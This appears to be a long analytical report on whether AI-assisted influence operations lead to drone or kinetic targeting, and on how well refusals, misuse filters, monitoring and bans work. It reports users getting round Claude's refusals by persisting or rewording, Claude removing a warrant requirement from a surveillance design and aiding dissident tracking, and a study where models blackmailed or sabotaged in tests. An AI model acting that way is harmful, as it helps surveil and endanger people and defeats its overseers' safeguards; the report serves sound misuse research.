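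The operators also used the agent to impersonate a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that the account was AI-assisted. The operators used roughly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations for their psychological dossiers on people inside Iran. The coordination worked in that one agent served many tasks under one set of rules. But there was no sign that the material spread beyond the network's own outlets, which the operation's Category Two rating reflects.

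The drone project came from Russia. Anthropic believes the team behind it was a small group of freelancers with ties to a regional university who did both civilian and military work. From mid-May 2026, the team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write software for a swarm of small explosive drones. The design gave the drones a shared memory and a way to keep working together when some of them failed. A small onboard language model would choose between attacking, observing and returning. The team intended the swarm to select targets, including people, and attack without human approval.

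The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of the low-level code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic describes no flight or attack by the swarm, and it could not verify the team's claims of Russian government funding. Including fault tolerance in a design also falls far short of building a swarm that survives jamming, so the case shows more about what the team was trying to build than about what it could do.

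Claude did a different job in each case, and a model could be excellent at one and poor at the other. In the Iranian operation, Claude did the work that the shared memory coordinated, so the operation depended on its ability to follow standing instructions and write in someone else's voice. In the Russian project, Claude was the programmer, and the drones would have coordinated using the code it wrote and a much smaller model.

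Nothing in either case suggests that the Iranian network worked on weapons or that the Russian team ran propaganda. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the Russian team did only ordinary freelance work, which suggests that the team came to drone software through general programming. A weapons cell in Yemen also gave several Claude instances separate jobs as programmer, researcher and reviewer, but this coordinated the cell's engineering work, not its weapons.

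### What the US military has asked for

US Special Operations Command wants to buy influence tools and tools for finding and killing people. The Intercept obtained a list of technology the command hopes to acquire within five to seven years. One item is "multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles" to increase the scale of influence operations. The system would collect online posts, respond to them, suppress dissenting arguments and test campaigns on simulated people and societies. It would also use information about its critics to write messages aimed at them. The same list includes cameras, sensors and directed-energy weapons.

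The list shows that one organisation wants both kinds of technology, but it does not include influence agents that control weapons. It describes what the command would like to have, which is little evidence of what works. A spokesman told The Intercept that people would oversee the AI systems and that the command's online influence work does not target Americans. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, thinks that AI tends to make influence campaigns stupider.

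The word "targeting" can make the overlap look larger than it is. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke argues that teams of agents could help the United States decide whom to message and when, by finding sources, checking each other's work and suggesting when and where to post. The targeting he describes is choosing an audience. Yayboke is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

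In a separate drone coordination programme, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into actions by groups of autonomous vehicles. According to The Decoder, Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI are competing, with xAI working on the full project, while OpenAI limits its role to voice control. OpenAI's share is closest to what its models already do, since interpreting a commander's order is a language task.

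### The nearest thing to a transfer test

None of these studies trained agents to run fake accounts and then tested them on coordinating drones. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest because its benchmark, SwarmBench, gave the same models several different group tasks. Agents moved around a grid, saw only the five-by-five block around them, and could send short messages to others nearby. They had to chase prey, synchronise, gather food, move as a flock and push a heavy obstacle out of the way.

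None of the 13 models was best at every task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini did well at chasing and foraging, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strong at synchronising. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero at moving the obstacle. Some groups of agents crowded together until no agent could move, and others split into clusters that did not share information.

The messages influenced what individual agents did next, but their content was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded. The agents' movements predicted success much better. This is a reason to doubt that skill at running fake accounts would help much with drones, since a network of fake accounts mostly has to align its messages.

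SwarmBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, without special training and only five times per task, so current models may be better and more consistent. Still, if skill at one movement task was a poor guide to skill at another on the same grid, success at scheduling posts should be an even poorer guide to flying drones. An influence team that took up drones could reuse its agent software to divide up research and programming, but would still have to build or buy flight control, radio links and collision avoidance.

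## Have influence operators moved on to physical harm?

A few influence operators have tried, and Russian recruiters who advertise on propaganda channels have gotten people to commit arson. But no group that was good only at persuasion is known to have become able to find and strike people by itself. Operations that used force or tried to relied on a security service or mercenary group that already had that ability, or on paid recruits.

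### Denouncing people to the security forces

The most direct attempt was in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to write material for a local radio station. Anthropic reports that the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to wording that relied on anonymous sources. Anthropic does not mention any arrest or attack that followed.

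The operator had useful connections for such a plan. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic links the operator to Wagner's influence branch, which it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023. The operator also kept updated records on opposition politicians, and it forged government documents, including communications from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. Anthropic doesn't say what the forgeries were for, but a forged letter from the gendarmerie would make an accusation more believable.

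Denouncing someone takes much less skill than carrying out a strike, because the operator only supplies a name and an accusation. The security forces find the person and arrest or shoot them. The accusation doesn't have to be true, and a false accuser may be trying to get a civilian onto the list, which a military relying on a classifier would consider an error. Success would depend on being believed, which is an influence skill, so persuasion carries over more directly here than in most of the other cases. Success would still not show that the operator could identify a real militant.

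This is the only one of Anthropic's nine influence cases in which it reports a request to use force against named people. In a separate hacking case, a French-speaking activist exposed people to the public rather than to a state. The activist combined stolen and leaked records into a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a European political movement. Anthropic believes one person built the whole service. It reports no resulting violence, though it would have no way of knowing who used the service or why.

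### Profiles that serve both persuasion and coercion

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic traced the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. The system mapped users' locations, sorted people into six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural), and labelled those in the diaspora as supporters or opponents of the government. Its briefings, written in formal Arabic, recommended counter-narratives.

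S2T's system used the same posts to produce counter-narratives, which are useful to a propagandist, and lists of opponents and their locations, which are useful to a security service that wants to detain them. The account was also preparing more than 255 fake personas. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories found an S2T brochure in leaked Colombian military files that advertised fake accounts for infiltrating private groups, followed by phishing and hacking devices. Anthropic caught the new system at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used it for phishing or hacking against real targets. The case shows that a company designed a product for both propaganda and locating opponents, but not that the product harmed anyone.

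Another operation, which Anthropic links with high confidence to United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials, also kept files on individuals. Its declared aim was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. One operator used Claude to profile prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and to compile dossiers on United Nations experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The operator also managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council.

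The work Anthropic describes is lobbying and discrediting people, although the operator named the AI persona "Deadshot" and Anthropic calls some of the files "targeting lists". Anthropic couldn't confirm that the dossiers reached their intended readers, and it reports no physical harm. A file on a legislator's opinions would add little to what an attacker could already find out, since legislators work at a public address on a published timetable.

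The operation against Uyghurs in Syria came closer to military intelligence. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and some had recently joined the new Syrian army, in units that China designates as terrorist. An operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to analyse messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, to find people who might have access to those units and be open to pressure or payment. Claude then helped the operator write to them in Syrian dialect, translated their replies as they arrived, and advised on how convincing the approach was.

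The operator offered people money to report on the units and looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. It assesses, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator also used Claude to locate Uyghur businesses in Syria and planned a campaign to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad. Claude declined several requests, including ones for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas.

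In this case, one client used a single model for persuasion, profiling and some locating. The persuasion depended on knowing particular people, whereas personal data barely helped in the survey experiments. Information from a paid informant inside an armed unit could be used in the "find" step of a strike. It could just as well help China watch the fighters, threaten their families or press Syria to hand them over. Anthropic reports no attack on the units and doesn't say whether any informant was recruited. If the operator was working for state security, as Anthropic suspects, this was an intelligence operation that used persuasion from the start.

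### Recruiting saboteurs through propaganda channels

Russia's recruitment of saboteurs in Europe is the only route that has clearly led to physical harm. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) trace one attack to a propaganda channel. In June 2023, Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer from Leicester, joined a pro-Russian Telegram channel that had 47 other members. He was soon in touch with two profiles acting for Wagner, which offered him money for "missions".

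Earl passed the first mission to an online contact, Jake Reeves. Reeves recruited a friend, who brought in two more men. On 20 March 2024 they set fire to a warehouse in east London used by firms that sent goods to Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment. The fire caused about £1.3 million in damage and endangered people in nearby flats, but nobody was hurt. Of the five, only Earl knew at the time why someone wanted the building burned. Wagner's representatives complained that the job was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. They then directed Earl towards a Russian dissident businessman in London, but the police made arrests before he could carry out plans that included a kidnapping. The judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and Reeves to 12, according to the Reuters reporter Tobin.

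One of the two Wagner profiles was called Privet Bot ("Hi Bot"). Grey Zone, a Telegram channel that served as Wagner's mouthpiece, advertised it at least eight times in 2023 and 2024. For *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an investigation by the journalism network OCCRP, a reporter contacted the profile posing as an Estonian who needed money. Despite the profile's name, a real person seemed to be writing most of the replies. The recruiter asked about military experience and past crimes, and offered $10,000 or more for attacks on military equipment and for murder. He made no political argument beyond a few slogans, and when asked for an address, he told the reporter to suggest his own targets.

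This recruiter did almost no profiling or targeting. Grey Zone had about 550,000 subscribers, and the few who were willing to commit crimes identified themselves by writing in. This avoids the base-rate problem, which makes it hard for a classifier to pick out rare people. Estonian security analyst Indrek Kannik called the method "trash fishing" because few people respond but it costs very little to try.

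*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 Russia-linked incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, and identifies 172 people who took part. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) compiled the data with the think tank GLOBSEC. The 172 did not all come through Grey Zone, but even if they had, they would be about one in 3,200 of its subscribers. About 95 per cent of the 172 had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive, and ICCT could establish a clear pro-Kremlin stance for only 26 people, nearly all of whom also wanted payment. About a quarter of the 172 had criminal records, and friends often did the recruiting.

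ICCT counts Earl's group among the believers, whereas the judge put more weight on easy money as a motive. Either way, propaganda channels may have helped Wagner find a willing person more than they changed anyone's mind. Much of the persuasion that followed consisted of one acquaintance offering another cash.

Some evidence suggests that staff moved from persuasion to sabotage. Western officials told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Wagner's recruiters now enlist poor young Europeans for attacks. According to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), which summarises the report, these recruiters include former Wagner propagandists and had previously persuaded young men in rural Russia to fight in Ukraine. "They know their audience," one official said of Wagner's Telegram channels, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post. If these unnamed officials are right, knowledge of an audience carried over.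 But Wagner had fought in several wars by then, and its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had also founded the Internet Research Agency. He owned a propaganda business and a private army at the same time, so the propagandists never had to acquire the means of violence.

The main reason for the change seems to be a shortage of Russian officers. According to the risk firm Dragonfly, cited in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026), Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of recorded incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024. In between, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) notes that Moscow denies outsourcing such operations.

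The attacks are becoming more violent. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) summarises a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) for the 12 months to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14, and incidents involving explosives from 4 to 11. The IISS also says that Russia's overall intelligence activity in Europe declined. Its percentages imply that recorded incidents of all kinds fell from roughly 100 to roughly 90, so a larger share now involves fire or explosives. Unskilled recruits are still by far the largest group of perpetrators, but a growing number of semi-skilled ones use more complex methods.

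The Moscow Times' *Polish Court Jails Russian Activist and Wife for Spying for FSB* (2026) reports a July verdict that also covered a parcel-bomb plot. In August, a German court convicted a Ukrainian man over another parcel plot and found that the Russian organisers had used the shipments to look for future sabotage opportunities, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot*. Such verdicts are good evidence that the plots existed, but they are evidence about persuasion only if the court also traced how the organisers found their recruits, as the London court did.

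### Attacks staged for an audience

In some of these cases, the physical act was part of an influence operation. In September 2025, Serbian police arrested 11 people whom investigators linked to provocations in France and Germany, including pig heads left outside mosques in and around Paris and paint thrown on Jewish sites. French authorities attributed the acts to a hostile state, which ICCT identifies as Russia. The acts were meant to set communities against each other, so the news coverage mattered more than the damage.

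After the 2024 riots in Britain, Russian-backed Telegram channels posed as far-right groups and urged people to attack mosques and Muslims. They offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques. ICCT links the channels to Islamophobic graffiti at several sites in London in January 2025. The channels were directly trying to persuade people to commit violence, but they also offered money, and the known result was far milder than what they had asked for.

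Propagandists can also claim violence that never happened. One Grey Zone advert for Privet Bot showed industrial fires that pro-Russian saboteurs had supposedly started in Romania, but the footage came from earlier, unrelated accidents. Estonia's security service says such campaigns aim to spread fear and doubt about the state, and a convincing fake can do some of that without recruiting anyone.

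The campaign has mostly failed to influence European policy. The IISS finds that sabotage has not significantly reduced military aid for Ukraine or made European governments abandon it, and that European defence spending rose by about 12 per cent in 2024 and again in 2025.

### Actors with military aims from the start

The cases most like kinetic targeting came from people who showed no sign of having worked on influence operations. In one case, an Iran-linked operator used Claude to compile handbooks on US naval forces in the region from public information, with recommendations on what to target. The material included a list of US personnel named in captions to military photographs. Anthropic banned the account and shared what it knew with government authorities. It doesn't report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

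The personnel list involved a little profiling, but the rest concerned ships and equipment. The same account's other work was surveillance. It worked on software for mass surveillance inside Iran and analysed the membership of a private Telegram group with 244 members. Anthropic mentions no propaganda by this account. Iranian state bodies also used Claude for influence operations, in one case writing in the voice of a Revolutionary Guard spokesman, but Anthropic reports no connection between those accounts and the naval account.

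A China-based operator built software for suppressing air defences, which means jamming or destroying the radars and missiles that protect an area from aircraft. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. It ranked an opponent's sites by value and vulnerability and calculated which to suppress first. Partway through the project, the operator changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Anthropic believes the operator is a defence researcher with links to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences.

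The software ranks sites rather than people, so experience with audiences would not have helped anyone build it. That experience would not have helped in the rest of Anthropic's six conventional weapons cases either, which range from rocket guidance to buying restricted parts. Anthropic describes no influence work in any of them.

### SCL Group and Cambridge Analytica

The best-known company to have worked on both military and civilian persuasion is SCL Group, a British firm that studied audiences for governments and armed forces and trained NATO staff in communication. In 2013, it set up Cambridge Analytica to work on American elections, including Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then Donald Trump's in 2016. Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users and closed in 2018 after this became a scandal. By its own account, SCL had also advised election campaigns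 abroad since the 1990s, so its methods did not simply pass from military to political work.

SCL's military work was mostly persuasion, such as advising on how to reach a particular population. The company did much the same job as it moved between customers, and it never went from choosing an audience to choosing someone to strike. It can look like a link between propaganda and warfare because people sometimes describe its methods as weapons.

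SCL's profiling may not have been very good either. Britain's Information Commissioner, who regulates the use of personal data, concluded in 2020 that SCL had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. The Commissioner thought SCL's predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in its training data, and found that some SCL staff had doubted them.

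### Surveillance as the usual link

Most of the cases that connect influence with coercion involve files on individuals. The operator in Bangui tracked opposition politicians, S2T's system mapped government opponents, and the exiled Iranian opposition network kept dossiers on people inside Iran. A security service could use any of these files without reusing the posts or fake accounts. The information carries over, along with some of the skill needed to collect it.

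Government surveillance units often do this work and run influence operations on the side. One China-based contractor used Claude to produce daily briefings for officials that listed dissidents and activists as threats to stability. The briefings also included critical foreign reporting rewritten in approved language, and some contained recommendations for enforcement that only a state could carry out. In Iran, a security organisation used Claude to build part of a case-management system in which each person's file had a tab for "action". The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. An operator who worked alongside one of two Iranian surveillance units cloned the voices of three writers for propaganda.

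These organisations had the power to detain people before they ran influence operations. Their files help the police decide whom to summon or watch, and their propaganda helps justify those actions. A private marketing firm would not gain the same power by becoming more persuasive, but its files might become dangerous if it sold them to a government. Commercial operators are therefore the ones to watch for a real move from influence operations to physical harm, since they collect data on people and sell to whoever pays.

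Telegram recruitment is an exception, because it needed hardly any surveillance. It shows that persuasion, or at least advertising that offers payment, can lead to physical harm without good profiling. But the recruits could only attack things that were easy to find and poorly guarded, and often did so badly. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that the criminals Russia hires are unreliable and fairly easy to catch. Recruiting someone to burn a warehouse also requires far less capability than finding a moving person and hitting them with a missile.

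### What one company can miss

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sees only what people do with Claude. None of the influence, surveillance or weapons cases in its report involves recruiting saboteurs in Europe, although that is the best-documented way persuasion has led to violence. The recruiters may use another model or, as OCCRP's exchange suggests, hardly any AI.

Anthropic would probably never have found out if someone in Bangui had passed a name to the gendarmerie by telephone. Even its inquiry into the operator's use of Claude began partly because of a tip from All Eyes on Wagner.

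An operator who used Claude to write propaganda and a different model to locate people would appear in Anthropic's records only as a propagandist. Operators do combine models. The builder of the air-defence software connected it to a model running on an internal network, and a surveillance platform built for Mali's intelligence service runs entirely on local models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some banned or obstructed users had moved to open-source models (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). Anthropic may therefore lose sight of an operation that continues after a ban.

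Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted over about nine months, which may be too short a period to show an influence operator moving from propaganda into targeting. Earl took nearly nine months to get from joining a Telegram channel to arranging the fire, and an organisation might take years. Still, Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so it would probably have included a clear example of such a move if it had found one.

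Court records and incident counts start from the fire or the bomb, and investigators may never learn who wrote the messages that led to it, or with what software. These sources also lag behind events. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its February 2026 update, 29 predated the new monitoring period. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and its authorities rarely identified the people responsible.

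## Do refusals and misuse filters built for one use stop the other?

Refusals and misuse filters built for one use only partly stop the other. AI developers use several layers of safeguards, and whether a layer works against both influence operations and kinetic targeting depends mostly on what triggers it. A refusal can work against both if the model can detect that the user means to harm someone. A filter built to detect one dangerous topic usually has to be rebuilt for another. A ban stops all of a user's activity on one company's platform, but doesn't stop them from continuing elsewhere.

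### What each layer reacts to

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the written rules its users accept, bans deceptive campaigns, surveillance and weapons work under separate headings. The heading on campaigns covers fake personas, hidden sponsorship, and building or selling tools for them. The weapons heading covers software for targeting, fire control and engagement. Most of the "find" and "fix" work falls under the surveillance heading, which bans "battlefield management" and tracking people without their consent. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026, so the cases below fell under an earlier one.

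Some of these rules apply whatever the user's purpose. For example, users may not design a weapon for any reason unless Anthropic has agreed other terms with a government. Other rules depend on the purpose. The policy bans compiling a dossier on someone to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, but it allows journalism, which often involves the same research. A model can't apply this kind of rule without information about the user's purpose.

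A model can refuse a request because of its topic, its stated purpose or both, but the only information it has about the request is usually what the user has provided.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes misuse filters that check what users send and what the model writes. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a filter mainly recognises topics, so training it on nerve agents does not help it detect fake voters.

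Account monitoring looks across many sessions for patterns that no single request would reveal. If it finds a violation, the developer can ban the user. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Anthropic bans accounts for many kinds of violation, including use from countries it doesn't serve, so the total doesn't show how much propaganda or targeting the bans stop. But no company could have people investigate 8,000 accounts a day in depth, so most of this work has to be automatic.

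The last column of the table is a judgement based on the cases in the rest of this section.

| Layer | Reacts to | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Topic and purpose | Yes on paper, but it stops nobody by itself |
| Refusals | Topic and purpose, if the conversation reveals them | Often, when the harm is explicit |
| Misuse filters | Mostly topic | Poorly; each new topic needs its own examples |
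| Account monitoring | Patterns of behaviour | Partly; signs of concealment are similar, but the work looks different |
| Bans | The user, whatever the offence | Yes on the same platform, not beyond it |

### Refusals depend on a visible purpose

Anthropic banned 16 accounts operated by two linked Iranian surveillance units. Claude had refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. One unit obtained tools for identifying the people behind messaging accounts and phone numbers. It also obtained a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected users' identities from social networks. The other unit used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

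In this case, the refusals carried over between subjects, since Claude declined both propaganda and profiling when the units asked openly. But the refusals did not extend to requests for software that produces profiles. This gap is serious because a unit with the software can profile thousands of people without asking Claude again.

Refusals can also give way when a user persists. A Chinese police academy student asked Claude to take in material and write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". This control included intercepting people before they could file grievances, summoning them for coercive questioning, and closely monitoring their movements and communications.

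A state security bureau in the same cluster of cases met even less resistance. It used Claude for daily briefings on overseas dissidents, and asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic acknowledges that in one of the cases Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Asking when and where known dissidents will gather is close to the "fix" step of targeting, although the details of a public march are not hard to find and Anthropic's report describes no attack on it.

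Influence operators also got round refusals. Claude identified one of the Malaysian platform's documents as material for political defamation and refused to help, and the operators then negotiated milder wording. The radio operator in Bangui changed his approach after Claude refused to name people as militants. The safeguards generally worked less well when users hid the purpose of their work, whether they were producing propaganda, conducting surveillance or developing weapons.

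Anthropic gives a rough refusal rate for only one of these operations, by an Iranian group that built malware and phishing pages for use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's direct, openly malicious requests, and did less well when the purpose was harder to see. Even a 90 per cent refusal rate is weak protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, a user who made ten attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. But that user would also get about nine refusals, which a monitoring system could detect. Refusals are therefore more valuable when the developer tracks them across sessions.

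Anthropic's safeguards stopped many of the requests from the weapons cell in northern Yemen, but not all of them, and the cell continued. It used Claude Code to write and test guidance and control software. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

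These cases can't show whether Claude refuses targeting requests more reliably than influence requests. "Many" blocked requests could mean half of them or nearly all, and the operations asked for very different things. Selecting notable cases also distorts the picture in both directions, because it leaves out people who gave up after the first refusal and people Anthropic never detected.

### Why weapons work needed new filters

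After finding misuse such as the Yemeni cell's, Anthropic launched new classifiers to detect and block requests related to high-yield explosives and weapons development. It already had filters for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, as well as detection systems for influence operations. The need for new classifiers is good evidence that the existing safeguards did not cover conventional weapons well enough.

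Misuse is harder for the new filters to detect than for some of the older ones. Anthropic expects the new filters to be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Software that keeps a camera on a moving car could be used by a film crew or in an attack drone. A filter can flag words such as "warhead", but the most useful code for guiding a weapon may contain no such words.

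Influence operations pose the same problem. An operator in Kenya used one template to produce batches of political posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion, and reused it word for word to advertise retail brands. A filter for political content would miss the adverts. A filter that detected the template would catch both, but might also block an ordinary marketing firm that wanted 50 short posts under its own name.

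Procurement requests are even harder to filter. A manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft quotation requests for goods that probably went to the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane. The evidence of a military purpose was in the combination of goods, customers and shipping routes, which a filter that checks one message at a time would miss.

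Anthropic's biology filters are well developed, but they still let through some research that could be misused. In May 2026, the company found that a researcher outside the United States had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models and, by the company's estimate, gave limited help. The filters worked because they reacted to the topic, since the researcher had a credible institutional role and did not need to state a hostile aim. But Claude Opus 5 helped another user draft an entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The filters allowed this because the research explicitly aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen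 one.

A developer's choice of which models to protect most may not carry over either. Anthropic restricts biology and hacking most heavily on its Fable and Mythos models, and it found almost no misuse of those models in the period that the report covers. The restrictions may partly explain this, but so could price, limited access or undetected misuse. In the drone tests, however, Opus 5 guided weapons better than either Mythos model. A developer that ranked its models by hacking skill and protected only the top ones could therefore leave weaker safeguards on the model that is best at weapons work.

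Building a filter takes examples of the harm it should catch. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested an approach that takes less work. Instead of training a classifier, they searched open-weight models for individual neurons (small units inside the model) that already respond to harmful text. These neurons detected harm better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer might use them for some early protection against a new kind of misuse, then switch to a trained classifier after collecting examples.

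A filter can also block some activity while allowing or monitoring the rest. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a cybersecurity system that sorts activity into four groups, then allows, monitors or blocks it. A similar system for profiling might allow research on public opinion, monitor attempts to link accounts, and block requests to locate a named dissident. It would still have to tell these apart, which is easiest when users are open about what they are doing.

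### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring can reveal an operation whose individual requests look harmless. In one case, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The stated purpose was civilian research, but the application named a military research institute as the site of the work. Investigators followed up on the block and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

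Influence and weapons work share some warning signs. Operators of both kinds hid their location and opened accounts under false or disposable identities, so a monitoring system that looks for such concealment could catch either. It would also flag many people who are only hiding that they live in an unsupported country, so investigators would still need to find out what each flagged account was used for.

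A network of fake accounts produces many similar posts, whereas a drone team writes, runs and corrects code. Anthropic says that after each case it built detection around that operation's behaviour. Such detection may catch the same people if they return, but there is no reason to expect a detector based on a Kenyan posting campaign to flag a Yemeni rocket project.

Monitoring also works best when each account belongs to one user, which is often not the case. A single operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. The orthopoxvirus grant application came through an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. An investigator looking at that account would see the application mixed in with other customers' unrelated work.

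Once a company identifies and bans a user, the ban stops all of that user's activities on its service, even if the company detected only one of them. The ban on S2T's account stopped its work on both profiling and fake personas. The Iran-linked operator who compiled the naval handbooks lost the same account for building mass-surveillance software.

Companies can extend this protection by sharing information about misuse. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Sharing helps only among companies that control who uses their models.

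### What remains after a ban

Banning a user may not stop a system they have already built with Claude. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to design and build much of the software for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can identify people by voice, alert officers when someone on a watchlist enters a particular area, and write a dossier on any phone number. At the operator's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the design of the dossier feature. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's part in the development, but it did not affect the finished platform's operation, because the platform runs on the service's own computers with local models.

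A refusal at the design stage would have done more than the later ban, because users can keep running software they have already built, such as a surveillance tool or guidance program. The Yemeni cell also had an offline simulation toolkit that no longer needed Claude. Propaganda is different because the user has to keep asking for new posts, which a ban prevents.

Banned users can also switch to open-source models, and Axios reported that some had. The developers of the platform that served the virologists had it send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. They described this to Claude as a remedy for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days.

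How much a ban achieves depends on how good the alternative model is at the task. Kimi K3 was not far behind the best Claude models at locating people from their posts, and Anthropic found that another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5. On this evidence, someone who wanted to profile people would lose little by switching, while someone who wanted software to guide a drone into a vehicle would lose much more, because Kimi K3 rarely hit the target.

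This difference may not last, because open-weight models keep improving, and Anthropic itself warns against mistaking the gap for safety. A determined group could also use the best available closed model until it got caught, then switch.

### How far safety training generalises

If a developer could train a model to understand why it should not help people harm others, it might refuse harmful new uses without separate training for each. The best recent experiments on this idea are about a related problem, the model's own misconduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested older Claude models in fictional situations where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

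Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted almost the same temptations. This lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more training data.

Examples much less similar to the test, in which an AI gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on examples close to the test carried a further risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

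Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap that may help explain the Iranian case. Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models against harmful behaviour almost entirely on conversations in which they had no tools for tasks such as running code. This training carried over poorly when the models acted as agents. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced misconduct, even when the tools were of no use for the request.

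Perhaps Claude refused the Iranian units' requests for profiles because they resembled the conversations in its safety training, and accepted the software requests because they resembled ordinary programming. A simpler explanation is that the software requests were ambiguous. Many web tools collect user data, and a programmer often can't tell who will use them. Better training can help a model act on a harmful purpose it recognises, but it can't reveal one the user has hidden. A developer could find out which explanation matters more by testing the same model with the same harmful purpose in a conversation and in a programming task, and varying how plainly the user states it.

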